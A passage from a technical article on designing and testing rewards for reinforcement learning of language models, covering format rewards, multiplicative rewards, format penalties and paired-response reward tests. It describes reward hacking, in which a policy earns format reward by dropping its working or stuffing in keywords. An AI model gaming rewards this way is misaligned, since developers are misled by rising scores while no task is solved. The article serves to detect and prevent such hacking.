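A format reward doesn't by itself stop a policy from learning to divide. When all eight responses have a percent sign, each gets the same extra 0.1, which cancels out. If no response is right, the policy receives no signal, just as it would under a gate. The format reward is more harmful if the policy can earn it by abandoning the working, as happened in Egashira and colleagues' experiment when mentioning "python" was enough to pass. It also misleads a developer who watches only the total reward, because the total rises while the policy solves nothing.

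Verma's remedy is to multiply the format and correctness rewards instead of adding them, so that a wrong answer gets no reward whatever its format. Adding them can still work when the policy can solve the task. In his run on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the reward included both correctness and format and reached 2.96 out of about 3. A first attempt failed because a 256-token limit cut off every response before the answer.

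A format penalty can reduce the credit for a right answer without removing it. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models that were supposed to write one block of reasoning followed by one summary. Sometimes a model repeated the summary, with the right answer each time. The team subtracted 0.5 for a broken format, so a right answer still earned 0.5 instead of 1. A wrong answer in a broken format earned −0.5 instead of 0, so format still affected the update when every answer was wrong.

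Training succeeded, but the penalty probably contributed little, because penalized responses were rare and Mao and colleagues report that changing the size of the penalty had minimal effect. Jiao and colleagues' branch-and-rethink judge provides better evidence that a format penalty can work. Without one, the judge skipped its reasoning and lost accuracy. The format required there made the model reason, whereas requiring a percent sign only changes how the model writes its result.

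### Testing the reward before training

A developer can find many of these faults before training by scoring pairs of responses that differ in only one property. The difference between the two rewards measures how much that property affects the reward.

| Property | Response A | Response B | Result to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Says each side can bat twice in a Test match | Says each side can bat only once | A clearly higher |
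| Style | Plain text | The same words with some in bold | About equal |
| Value | Working and answer give 35% | Working and answer give 40% | A clearly higher |
| Form | Ends in 35% | Ends in 0.35 | A higher if the question asks for a percentage, B higher if it asks for a decimal, about equal if it asks for neither |
| Constraint: avoid the letter u | Says "a large city" | Says "a huge city" | A clearly higher |

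In the value pair, the working has to change along with the answer. Otherwise the wrong response also contradicts itself, and a judge could reject it for that reason without checking the arithmetic. In the form pair, only the wording of the question should change.

The test should also compare the differences with one another, because a reward can pass every constraint pair and still give style more weight than a constraint. As a simple rule, the largest difference due to style should be smaller than the smallest difference due to a fact, a value or a required form. The test should include some pairs with a plain correct response and a polished wrong one, like the hard comparisons in RM-Bench.

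About 100 pairs per property are enough to find large faults. If the reward ranks 90 of them correctly, the standard error is three percentage points. The prompts should come from the planned training set, because Shang and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted training results even less well than its accuracy on the training prompts did. Their analysis also suggests first fixing failures where the worse response scores above the policy's average for that prompt, since training makes such responses more likely.

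The developer can also check whether the policy will receive a training signal, which edited pairs can't show. This means sampling groups of eight responses from the untrained policy, scoring them with the combined reward and counting the groups in which all eight rewards are equal. Scoring the same responses separately on value, form and quality shows which component causes the differences. If scores within most groups differ only on form, the policy will learn form first. If rewards within most groups are equal, the developer can choose easier prompts or add partial credit.

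Finally, the test should include obviously bad responses, such as an empty answer, a lone percent sign or the required keywords repeated for a page. The flower-shop response met many of its constraints, and scoring a similar page by hand before training would have shown how much reward it could earn.
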